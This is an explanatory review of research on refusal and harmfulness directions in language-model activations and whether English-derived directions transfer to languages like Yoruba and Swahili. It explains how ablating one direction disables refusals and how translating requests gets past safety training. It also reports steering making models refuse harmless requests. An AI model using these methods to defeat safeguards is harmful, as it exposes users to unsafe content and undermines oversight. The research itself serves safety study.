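# Do Refusal, Harmfulness and Truth Directions Found in English Work in Other Languages?

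## How a safety direction is found in English and tested in another language

A large language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates step by step. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, and researchers have found that some of this behaviour corresponds to directions in the space of activations. Harmful requests tend to lie further along certain directions than harmless ones, and removing a particular direction can stop a model from refusing at all. Other directions separate true statements from false ones. Nearly all of this work began with English text, and the same directions may not work the same way in Swahili, Yoruba or Tajik. If they do not, a monitor built on an English direction may miss harmful requests in other languages, leaving people who write in those languages with weaker protection.

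*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) and *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) both note that developers do most safety training in English. People use the resulting models in many languages, so researchers began to ask whether directions found in English work in other languages too. In 2023, researchers found that translating a request could get a model to answer it instead of refusing. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) starts from this result. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 572 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. These compliance rates (the share of harmful requests that a model answers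 instead of refusing) don't show the cause. The model's activations may carry no usable sign of harm in Yoruba, or they may carry one that fails to produce a refusal.

### The residual stream

A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a small feed-forward network adds the result of processing each token separately. The running total for a token is called its residual stream. Because layers add to this total rather than replace it, later layers can still use what an early layer added along some direction.

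Every activation has a layer and a token position, and both matter. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole prompt. Chat models also wrap the user's request in a template, with fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's reply. Researchers call the markers that follow the request "post-instruction tokens". Many safety studies take their activations from these tokens, just before the model starts to write.

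### Difference in means

The standard recipe comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless English instructions, recorded the activations at a given layer and position, averaged each group and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

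The vector r is the difference in means, that is, the difference between the two groups' average activations. Averaging removes most of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as topic, and subtracting removes whatever the two groups share. Dividing r by its length, which is the distance between the two averages, gives the unit direction u = r / ‖r‖. The projection of any activation x on this direction is a single number, s = x · u. If the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, s is the harmfulness score.

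The method captures any systematic difference between the two groups of prompts, including unintended ones. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from collections of attack prompts and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so r could in principle also reflect differences in style. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, guarded against this by rewriting each of 385 harmful prompts into a harmless version with the same structure and length.

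Each combination of layer and post-instruction position yields a candidate r. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and chose the vector that best switched refusal off and on while changing little else. The layer from which a study takes its direction is called the extraction layer.

### Ablation and addition

Two interventions show whether a direction has any influence on what the model does. Ablation deletes an activation's component along the direction:

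x′ = x − (x · u) u

Afterwards the score along u is zero for every prompt. Arditi and colleagues applied this at all layers and all token positions. Addition, also called steering, pushes the activation along the direction instead:

x′ = x + αr

Here they intervened only at the extraction layer, again at all token positions, with the intervention strength α set to 1.

They tried both on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. After ablation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation mostly preserved general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before ablation and 79.8% after, although its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions,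 fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. The experiments require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can run them only on models whose weights are public.

Later work has qualified the word "single" in the title. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals for safety and for underspecified requests, and found them geometrically distinct. Yet steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied only behaviour, using factor analysis on which requests models refused. One factor dominated on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, but the result was borderline on another set, XSafety. The steering result means that a geometric difference between directions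 from two languages does not by itself show that they have different effects.

### Refusal is not the same as harmfulness

Arditi and colleagues called their direction a refusal direction because of what it did, but allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

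Zhao and colleagues first found that leaving out the post-instruction tokens, the template tokens that follow the user's request, lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. They then looked at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. At the last token of the request, the activations for these cases mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last post-instruction token, the activations grouped by whether the model refused. They therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request (harmful minus harmless) and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token (refused minus accepted). On Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

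Adding either direction made Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases for harmfulness and 100% for refusal, so this test could not distinguish them. In another test, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. The correct reply for a harmless request is therefore "No", which also looks like a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the replies to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". If both directions only made the model more reluctant, their effects should not have differed in this way. The evidence is in English, but it gives good reason not to treat a failure to refuse as proof that a model has failed to detect harm.

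The multilingual literature does not name these directions consistently. Wang and colleagues subtract harmless from harmful activations and call the result a refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues do essentially the same subtraction but call the result a harmfulness direction. Oppong and colleagues use the term "refusal direction", as Wang and colleagues do.

| Study | Name used | What the researchers subtract | Token position |
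|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless | Best-performing post-instruction token |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmfulness direction | Harmful minus harmless | Last token of the request |
| Zhao and colleagues | Refusal direction | Refused minus accepted | Last post-instruction token |
| Wang and colleagues | Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless, without harmful prompts that the model leans towards answering | Best-performing post-instruction token |
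| Aziz and colleagues | Harmfulness direction | Harmful minus harmless | Final token |
| Oppong and colleagues | Refusal direction | Unsafe minus safe | Final input token |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Refusal direction | Refused minus complied | Last post-instruction token |

It is safer to classify a direction by its function. A direction is a refusal direction if removing it stops a model refusing and adding it makes the model refuse. It is a harmfulness direction if harmful requests score higher along it than harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them. The same vector can be both. Aziz and colleagues derived a "harmfulness direction" from pooled activations in ten well-resourced languages, and removing it cut refusal in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B, so it is also a refusal direction. Oppong and colleagues found a vector that separates unsafe from safe English prompts,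 but they analysed geometry without intervening on the model's replies, so they did not establish that the vector controls refusal in the models they studied. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where a model identifies harm, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the template.

### Four tests of transfer

Researchers who ask whether an English direction "transfers" may be running any of four tests, and a direction can pass one and fail another.

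**Cosine similarity** compares two directions without looking at behaviour. The researcher repeats the subtraction with prompts in the other language and measures the angle between the two results:

cos = (r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity near 0, so even a moderate value can be far from chance. Oppong and colleagues found a similarity of 0.46 between English and Swahili in Llama. They also report a "retained component", which measures length as well as angle, and by that measure Swahili kept only 27% of the English signal. This figure is lower because the Swahili difference vector was about 59% as long as the English one, and 0.46 times 0.59 is 0.27.

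A high cosine between two languages' directions shows that the average activation shifts in a similar direction from harmless to harmful prompts in both languages. It does not show that individual harmful and harmless prompts separate cleanly, or that the direction affects refusal. A low cosine is also hard to interpret, because it may depend on the layer. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the English and Bashkir directions were almost perpendicular at layer 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, where they were extracted, but closer around layers 35 to 40.

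**The AUC of projections** measures detection. The researcher projects prompts in the other language onto the English direction and computes the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC shows that the English direction still separates harmful from harmless requests, but not that the model uses that information when it decides how to reply. A cut-off chosen in English may also fail in the other language, since AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Ifebi and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, for each language. Such a probe can succeed by finding a new direction, so its success shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the English direction captures it.

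**Ablation** tests control. If removing the English direction makes a model comply with harmful requests in Thai, then refusal in Thai depends on that direction. Damage to the model in general could produce a similar result, which is why Wang and colleagues discarded candidate vectors that disturbed its other predictions too much. Ablation also runs out of room where a model hardly refuses to begin with. Ivanova found that Qwen2.5-14B already complied with 92.0% of harmful requests in Tajik, and removing the English direction raised this to 99.1%. That is a rise of only 7 percentage points, but it covers most of the distance to 100%. She therefore divides the rise by the room available:

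Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For Tajik this comes to about 0.89. The correction is sensible, but when little room is left, a few answers can change the ratio a lot.

**Addition** tests whether the direction can cause refusals. If adding the English direction makes a model refuse harmful requests in Yoruba, then the direction can cause refusals in Yoruba, though a Yoruba request may never move the activation that far on its own. Adding the direction strongly enough makes a model refuse everything, as the yoga example suggests, so a convincing test also counts refusals of harmless requests in the same language.

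### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's harmfulness score exceeds 2. In English, harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful prompts score 4. In another language, the averages are −1 and 1. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

In English the model refuses nearly every harmful prompt. In the other language it refuses only about 2% of them, and a typical harmful prompt scores 1, well short of 2. The direction still ranks prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. The cosine similarity may be exactly 1, because subtracting one average from the other cancels any shift that affects both groups equally. A researcher who relied on these two tests would report excellent transfer even though the safeguard barely works in that language.

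Ablation sets every score to 0, so the model stops refusing in both languages, but refusal falls by nearly 100 percentage points in English and by only about 2 in the other language. Adding 2 to every score in the other language raises the average to 1 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, and the model then refuses about 2% of harmless prompts and 98% of harmful ones. The right amount to add depends on the language, because adding 2 in English would raise the average harmless score to 2, the refusal threshold, and the model would refuse half of the harmless prompts.

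The example is plausible, although real models have no such sharp cut-off. Ifebi and colleagues model refusal the same way, as a threshold on the projection, and Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts score lower in languages with less training data. Aziz and colleagues also found that some requests were still not refused after they added the direction, which a simple threshold does not explain.

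### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, however many people speak it. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers by Ivanova's count, more than Polish with 40 million, but it ranks two classes lower on the 0-to-5 scale she uses for language-technology resources.

Developers rarely publish what their models trained on, so researchers use proxies for how much training data each language had. Aziz and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They count a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Ifebi and colleagues sort 18 languages into four tiers. They place Swahili in the "mid-low" tier with Turkish and Hindi, while Aziz and colleagues count it as low-resource. Polish is high-resource by its Common Crawl share, but Wang and colleagues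 mention it among their mid- and low-resource languages. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore concern quite different languages in different papers.

The amount of general text in a language, however well measured, does not determine how much safety training covers that language. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language on the Common Crawl measure, and with 6.1% in Arabic, a medium-resource one. Wang and colleagues therefore also label languages by model behaviour. They call a language safety-aligned if a given model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, so the same language can qualify in one model and not in another. They apply the label rather generously, counting Thai as safety-aligned although Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21.0% of the harmful requests in Thai.

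## The view that one refusal direction serves every safety-trained language

Wang and colleagues argue in a 2025 NeurIPS paper that a model has a single refusal direction, which controls refusal in every language in which the model has learned to refuse reliably. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refuses nearly all harmful requests in English but few in Yoruba. A more complicated explanation for this gap would be that safety training builds a separate refusal mechanism in each language, and that the mechanism works well in English and poorly elsewhere.

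This view has two versions. In the English-centric version, a direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. In the universal version, English has no special role, and a direction computed from German prompts would control refusal in Korean about as well as one computed from English prompts. The universal version is the stronger claim and needs its own experiment, since English dominates both the training text and the safety training.

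### The PolyRefuse dataset

To test both versions, Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. They took the English prompts from the collections that Arditi and colleagues used, then used Google Translate to translate them into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The languages come from seven families and use seven writing systems. Every language has the same prompts, so a difference in refusal between two languages cannot come from a difference in topic.

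This result could still come from the translation. Wang and colleagues checked for this by translating the harmful test prompts back into English and scoring how closely their meaning matched the originals, out of 100. Dutch scored 91.4 and Yoruba 72.4, the lowest of the 11 scores they report. They consider this good enough, and it probably is for most prompts, but some harmful requests may have lost part of their meaning in Yoruba.

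For each language they followed the recipe of Arditi and colleagues, with 128 prompts of each kind to compute candidate directions and 32 to choose among them, and kept 572 harmful prompts for the final test. Before drawing the samples, they removed the harmful prompts that the model leaned towards answering. They judged this from the first token of the reply. In each language they collected the tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" in English and "Ich" in German, and computed:

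refusal score = log(total probability of refusal tokens) − log(total probability of all other tokens)

The score is above zero when the model gives refusal openings more than half of the probability. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that scored below zero, with good reason, because a prompt the model is about to answer is of little use for finding what refusal looks like inside the model. But in a language where the model rarely refuses, the filter keeps only an unusual minority of the harmful prompts, and the direction depends on that minority.

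The researchers scored the final test by translating each reply into English and running it through WildGuard, an open classifier that labels replies as refusals or compliance. A compliant reply isn't always harmful. When Wang and colleagues disabled refusal in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, and asked in Korean for a campaign to shame overweight people, the model wrote one encouraging people to feel good about their bodies. They report that such cases are a fairly small share of the total.

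### Removing the English direction

Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 29.2% of the harmful requests in Korean, well above its rate in English and far below its rate in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B was the most cautious of the three models whose figures are reported in full, complying with 0.4% of requests in English, 7.9% in Korean and 56.6% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.6% in English and 74.0% in Yoruba.

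Wang and colleagues then ablated the English direction in Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Yi models. Compliance rose steeply in every model and every safety-aligned language, whatever the script or language family. It also rose in Yoruba, where the models refused less to begin with. Gemma-2-9B's compliance in Yoruba went from 57% to 87%, closing about 70% of the gap to full compliance. So most of Gemma's refusals in Yoruba seem to depend on a direction computed without any Yoruba text.

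The researchers also checked that ablating the English direction in Llama-3.1-8B had not simply damaged the model. Ablation cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while the MMLU score went from 68.5% to 68.0% and the score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, barely changed. They also ablated two other difference vectors, taken from different layers and token positions. One left the refusal rate at 100%. The other cut it to 55% but also lowered the ARC-C score from 52.4% to 32.8%. Removing just any difference between harmful and harmless prompts is therefore not enough to eliminate refusal, and removing the chosen direction does little damage to the model's general ability, at least on these benchmarks.

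### Directions taken from other languages

The experiment described so far supports only the English-centric version. To test the universal version, Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each one in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each direction raised compliance towards or past 90% in all the safety-aligned languages. In Yoruba, compliance on Gemma rose from about 58% to over 90% with each of the three directions. Ablating directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also raised compliance substantially in most languages.

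This is strong evidence, because a model could have learned separate mechanisms for refusing in Thai and in German, which share neither a script nor a language family. If it had, removing the Thai direction would not have stopped it from refusing in German.

The result leaves open whether the shared direction is neutral between languages. A model might convert every request into something close to English before deciding whether to refuse, in which case the directions extracted from German and Thai prompts would be the English direction. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models often process other languages through English. Their definition of universality requires only that directions from different languages work about equally well, so a neutral direction and an English one would both satisfy it.

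Yoruba was the exception. A direction computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to most other languages on Llama and Qwen, and somewhat better on Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do. This is why the paper's title limits the claim to "safety-aligned languages". That label is broad enough to include Japanese and Korean, whose directions transferred well even though Llama answered a quarter or more of the harmful requests in those languages. Apparently, a model does not have to refuse nearly every harmful request in a language to yield a useful direction, but it must refuse often enough for researchers to estimate one.

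The ablation results suggest that the Yoruba direction failed because the model refuses so seldom in Yoruba that the average picks up mostly noise, rather than because it represents refusal differently there. If Yoruba refusals depended on a separate direction, removing the German or Chinese direction should not have stopped them, but on Gemma it mostly did. Ivanova found the same asymmetry with other languages. The English direction controlled refusal in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, but directions from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model hardly refuses, did not work reliably in any language.

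### Adding the direction

Wang and colleagues also added the direction, which reduced compliance with harmful requests to nearly zero in most languages. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, where compliance on Gemma-2-9B fell from 58% to 28%.

The direction turned about half of the harmful answers in Yoruba into refusals. This fits poorly with a simple version of the universal view, in which one direction controls refusal in every language and Yoruba prompts merely activate it too weakly. If that were right, a push of the right size should close the gap. The push may have been too small for Yoruba, or later parts of the model may work less well in Yoruba, so that even a strong signal does not reliably produce a refusal. The figures fit either explanation. The test prompts were also all harmful, so the result does not show how many ordinary requests the model would refuse after the same push.

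### Parallel directions

To explain why the directions transfer, Wang and colleagues computed a difference in means for each language and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity. The directions were roughly parallel, with the highest similarity near the layer from which the researchers had extracted them. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, arrows from harmless to harmful prompts also point in similar directions across languages.

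Parallel directions would explain the ablation results, because ablating a direction also removes whatever runs parallel to it. Suppose that the English and Thai directions have a cosine similarity of c. Ablating the English direction then removes a share c of the Thai difference vector and leaves a perpendicular remainder, whose length relative to the original is:

remainder = √(1 − c²)

When c is 1, nothing remains. But even when c is 0.9, the remainder is 44% as long as the original vector, so much of the Thai difference between harmful and harmless prompts can survive the ablation. Refusal in Thai still collapses almost completely, so it probably depends mostly on the part of that difference that Thai shares with English.

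This shared part concerns refusals of harmful requests, the only kind that PolyRefuse tests. Models also refuse requests that are incomplete or that they cannot carry out, and a direction that works across languages need not control these refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which does not address the multilingual question, reports that ablating a safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but that models still refused roughly 30–50% of these other requests.

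### Weak separation as the cause of jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues argue that every safety-aligned language shares the refusal direction, yet Llama refuses much less in Korean than in English. They attribute the gap to the model separating harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. In their plots, English prompts form two distinct clusters, while the clusters in other languages overlap, most visibly on Llama. The harmful prompts that a model answered lie between the clusters.

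To measure the separation, they used the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well data fall into groups. For a given prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group, and let b be its average distance to the prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the prompt lies much closer to its own group than to the other. A score of 0 means it is equally far from both, and a negative score means it lies closer to the other group. The silhouette score for a language is the average over all its prompts.

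The table shows these scores alongside the compliance rates from the same paper. English comes first, followed by the other languages in order of increasing silhouette score on Llama.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: silhouette | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B: compliance | Gemma-2-9B: silhouette | Gemma-2-9B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
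| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Korean | 0.25 | 29.2% | 0.22 | 23.4% | 0.29 | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues point out that English has the highest separation score in all three models. Results for the other languages fit the account poorly. On Llama, harmful and harmless prompts separate better in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22), yet the model nearly always refuses harmful requests in German and seldom does in Yoruba. Across the five other languages on Llama, better separation almost always goes with more compliance with harmful requests, the reverse of what the account predicts. On Qwen, Yoruba again has the best separation after English and by far the highest compliance.

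Gemma fits better, because Yoruba has both the lowest silhouette score and the highest compliance on that model. Even on Gemma, though, German and Korean have almost the same score, and compliance is more than five times as high in Korean. Ivanova found stronger support in Qwen2.5-14B, where the silhouette score falls from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir, and refusal falls in nearly the same order. But her score for Yoruba is less than a third of the one Wang and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family. Both models refuse poorly in Yoruba, so a score that differs this much between them is unlikely to measure the main cause of the poor refusal.

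The silhouette score also has a limitation that would explain the mismatch. It measures how well separated the two groups are, but not where either group lies relative to the point at which the model refuses. In the worked example from the previous section, the scores would be about 0.86 in English and 0.7 in the other language. Both are very high, even though the safeguard barely works in the other language.

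The distances also reflect every difference between the prompts, not only their position along the refusal direction. PolyRefuse uses the same prompt collections as Arditi and colleagues, so its harmful and harmless prompts may likewise differ in style. Some of the separation in Yoruba could come from these differences, in which case the score would overstate how well the model recognises harm in Yoruba, and the weak-separation account might still be right. Testing that account properly would require harmful and harmless prompts matched for style, and a measure of separation along the refusal direction alone.

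On current evidence, weak separation is a reasonable explanation for why other languages do worse than English. But it does not explain the larger gap on Llama and Qwen, where Yoruba does much worse than German.

### What the "jailbreak vector" adds

Wang and colleagues also compared the harmful prompts that a model answered and those that it refused. They call the average difference between the two groups' activations a jailbreak vector. The vector is mainly useful for testing whether this difference influences what the model does.

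When the researchers subtracted the vector from the activations of harmful prompts that the models had answered, the models refused at least 75% of them, and in many cases all of them. The reverse change made the models answer some prompts they had refused, between about 20% and 40% on Qwen and Gemma and between 21% and 100% on Llama, depending on the language. The paper's main text gives a range of 20–70%, which is narrower than its detailed results.

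When a harmful prompt gets through in German or Japanese, shifting the model's activations is usually enough to bring the refusal back, so the refusal mechanism can still act on these prompts. Some of the percentages must rest on few prompts, though, since Gemma answered only eight of the 572 German test prompts (1.4%).

The experiment is weaker evidence for the weak-separation account than it may seem. An answered prompt could lie between the clusters because the model only partly recognised the harm, or because it recognised the harm but produced only a weak signal to refuse. Shifting the activation could restore refusal in both cases. The experiment also covered only German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese, leaving out Yoruba, where the failure is worst and the silhouette scores are hardest to reconcile with the account.

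### Support from other groups

Several other results suggest a shared direction. The pooled direction of Aziz and colleagues, described in the previous section, also removed refusal in ten well-resourced languages at once. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that English activations alone could restore refusal in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, although the transfer failed under some conditions.

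*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) extends the finding to a different kind of model. A masked diffusion model starts with a blank reply and fills it in over several passes, whereas Llama, Qwen and Gemma write one token after another. Tests between English and Chinese on one such model, LLaDA-8B, suggested that the two languages share the features behind refusal. LLaDA's refusal direction had no effect when the researchers transferred it to a conventional model, so languages may share a direction within one model even if different models do not. The language test was also fairly easy, because English and Chinese are the two main languages in LLaDA's training text.

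The largest set of figures from an independent group comes from Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They used language models to generate 1,400 harmful test prompts directly in each of 12 European languages, instead of translating them from English. They then compared ordinary Llama models with public versions from which someone else had already removed a refusal direction. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful reply. Averaged over the 12 languages, it rose from 10.3% in the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to 59.4% in the version with the direction removed, and from 3.0% to 67.9% for the 70-billion-parameter models.

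The increase appeared in all 12 languages, but its size varied widely. In the smaller model, the rate reached 79.0% in Polish and 74.7% in English, but only 41.9% in Lithuanian and 26.2% in German. Wang and colleagues, however, found an almost complete collapse of refusal in German, among other languages. The gap may be partly due to the different measures, since a model can comply without producing anything harmful.

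These figures support the universal view only indirectly. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not make the ablated models, and they do not say what language the prompts used to find the removed direction were in, though it was probably English. The smaller model is named NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, which suggests that it may differ from the ordinary Llama in more than the ablation. The larger model's score is probably inflated by the way the test prompts were selected. The researchers used this 70-billion-parameter ablated model to write the unsafe answers in their dataset, and kept only the prompts for which a safety classifier had judged its answers unsafe.

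They also tested whether safety training carries over between languages. They trained the ablated 8-billion-parameter model on 2,889 English examples that paired a refusal with a harmful answer and marked the refusal as the better reply. This cut the average attack success rate from 59.4% to 2.5%, with the highest rate, 6.2%, in Latvian. Training only on Latvian examples transferred much less well, leaving the rate in English at 35.0%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with directions, where English worked well as a source and Yoruba did not.

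Krasnodębska and colleagues nonetheless conclude that English-only training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages, and their results support this. After the same kind of training, the larger model still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of the test prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with almost none in English. The smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language, and its share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Some of its apparent safety in those languages may therefore come from switching to another language, so a user who writes in Slovenian would be better protected than before but might not be able to read the refusal.

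## The view that models detect harm in low-resource languages but do not act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Burmese may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it but not refused. Aziz and colleagues argue that in low-resource languages, models usually detect the harm but fail to act on it by refusing. They call Wang and colleagues' weak-separation explanation incomplete, because harmful and harmless prompts can separate well even in a language in which the model seldom refuses.

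Fixing a model that has no information about harm in Burmese takes data and training, but a small adjustment might be enough if the model has the information and does not use it. If this view is correct, a direction computed from well-resourced languages should still separate harmful from harmless prompts in Burmese, which can be tested.

### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, using Google Translate to add Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. By their Common Crawl measure, ten are high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each reply was a refusal.

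On average, the models refuse 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The decline is much steeper in Qwen and Llama than in Gemma.

| Model | Requests | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 0.9% | 2.5% | 13.5% |
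| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmless | 1.7% | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 0.6% | 1.1% | 5.9% |

The harmless requests test whether the models have simply become erratic in these languages. Refusal of harmless requests stays fairly low in the low-resource tier, averaging about 10%, or 6.5% without Yoruba. But Qwen's refusals have almost nothing to do with harm in two of the languages. In Yoruba, it refuses 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refuses 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones.

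The refusal rates are approximate. Human annotators checked 600 of the low-resource replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, only GPT-4o-mini had counted the reply as a refusal, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. The choice of judge can make a large difference. Gemma refuses 66.6% of harmful Yoruba requests by GPT-4o-mini's count, but only about 43% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who used WildGuard.

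The drop in refusal that Aziz and colleagues measured may overstate how much more harm the models do in low-resource languages, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) suggests that such replies are common. In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of replies that failed to provide a usable answer rose from 8.2% in English to 22.0% in four lower-resource languages. Refusal stayed near 25%, and average harm fell from 64.3% to 52.7%.

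### Reading harm with a pooled direction

Aziz and colleagues looked for a sign of harm inside the models using their pooled direction from the ten high-resource languages. They ablated this direction at each layer and kept the layer where refusal of harmful requests fell most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Refusal dropped nearly to zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two. The pooled direction worked better than one computed from English alone in Qwen and Gemma, and about equally well in Llama. The paper does not quantify the gain, so the contribution of the other nine languages is unclear.

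These ablations used prompts in high-resource languages. They show that the direction controls refusal in those languages, but they do not test its role in Swahili or Khmer.

In their main test of whether models detect harm in those languages, Aziz and colleagues projected prompts from all 23 languages onto the pooled direction and measured how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The AUC was far above chance in every language and above 0.85 in most. It was high even in some cases where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. Their argument rests mainly on these results, because a model with no information about harm in a language could not produce such scores.

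How good is an AUC of 0.85? Suppose the harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, whose averages lie d standard deviations apart. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations,

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

error rate at the best cut-off = Φ(−d / 2)

An AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a d of about 3.3, and the best possible cut-off would then misclassify 5% of the prompts. At 0.85, d is about 1.5, and a safeguard using the best cut-off would miss about 23% of harmful requests and block about 23% of harmless ones. Plenty of information therefore survives at an AUC of 0.85, but that score is a poor basis for calling the representation "intact", as Aziz and colleagues do at one point.

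### Lower scores and larger pushes

Aziz and colleagues found that, in all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages score lower along the pooled direction than harmful prompts in English or German. On their account, a model refuses once the score passes some internal threshold, and many harmful prompts in Swahili or Khmer fall short of it, so the model can have information about the harm and still not refuse.

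They tested this by adding the direction at strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Refusal of harmful requests rose in the low-resource languages too, but it peaked at a higher strength than in the high-resource ones. This is what one would expect if low-resource prompts start further from the threshold.

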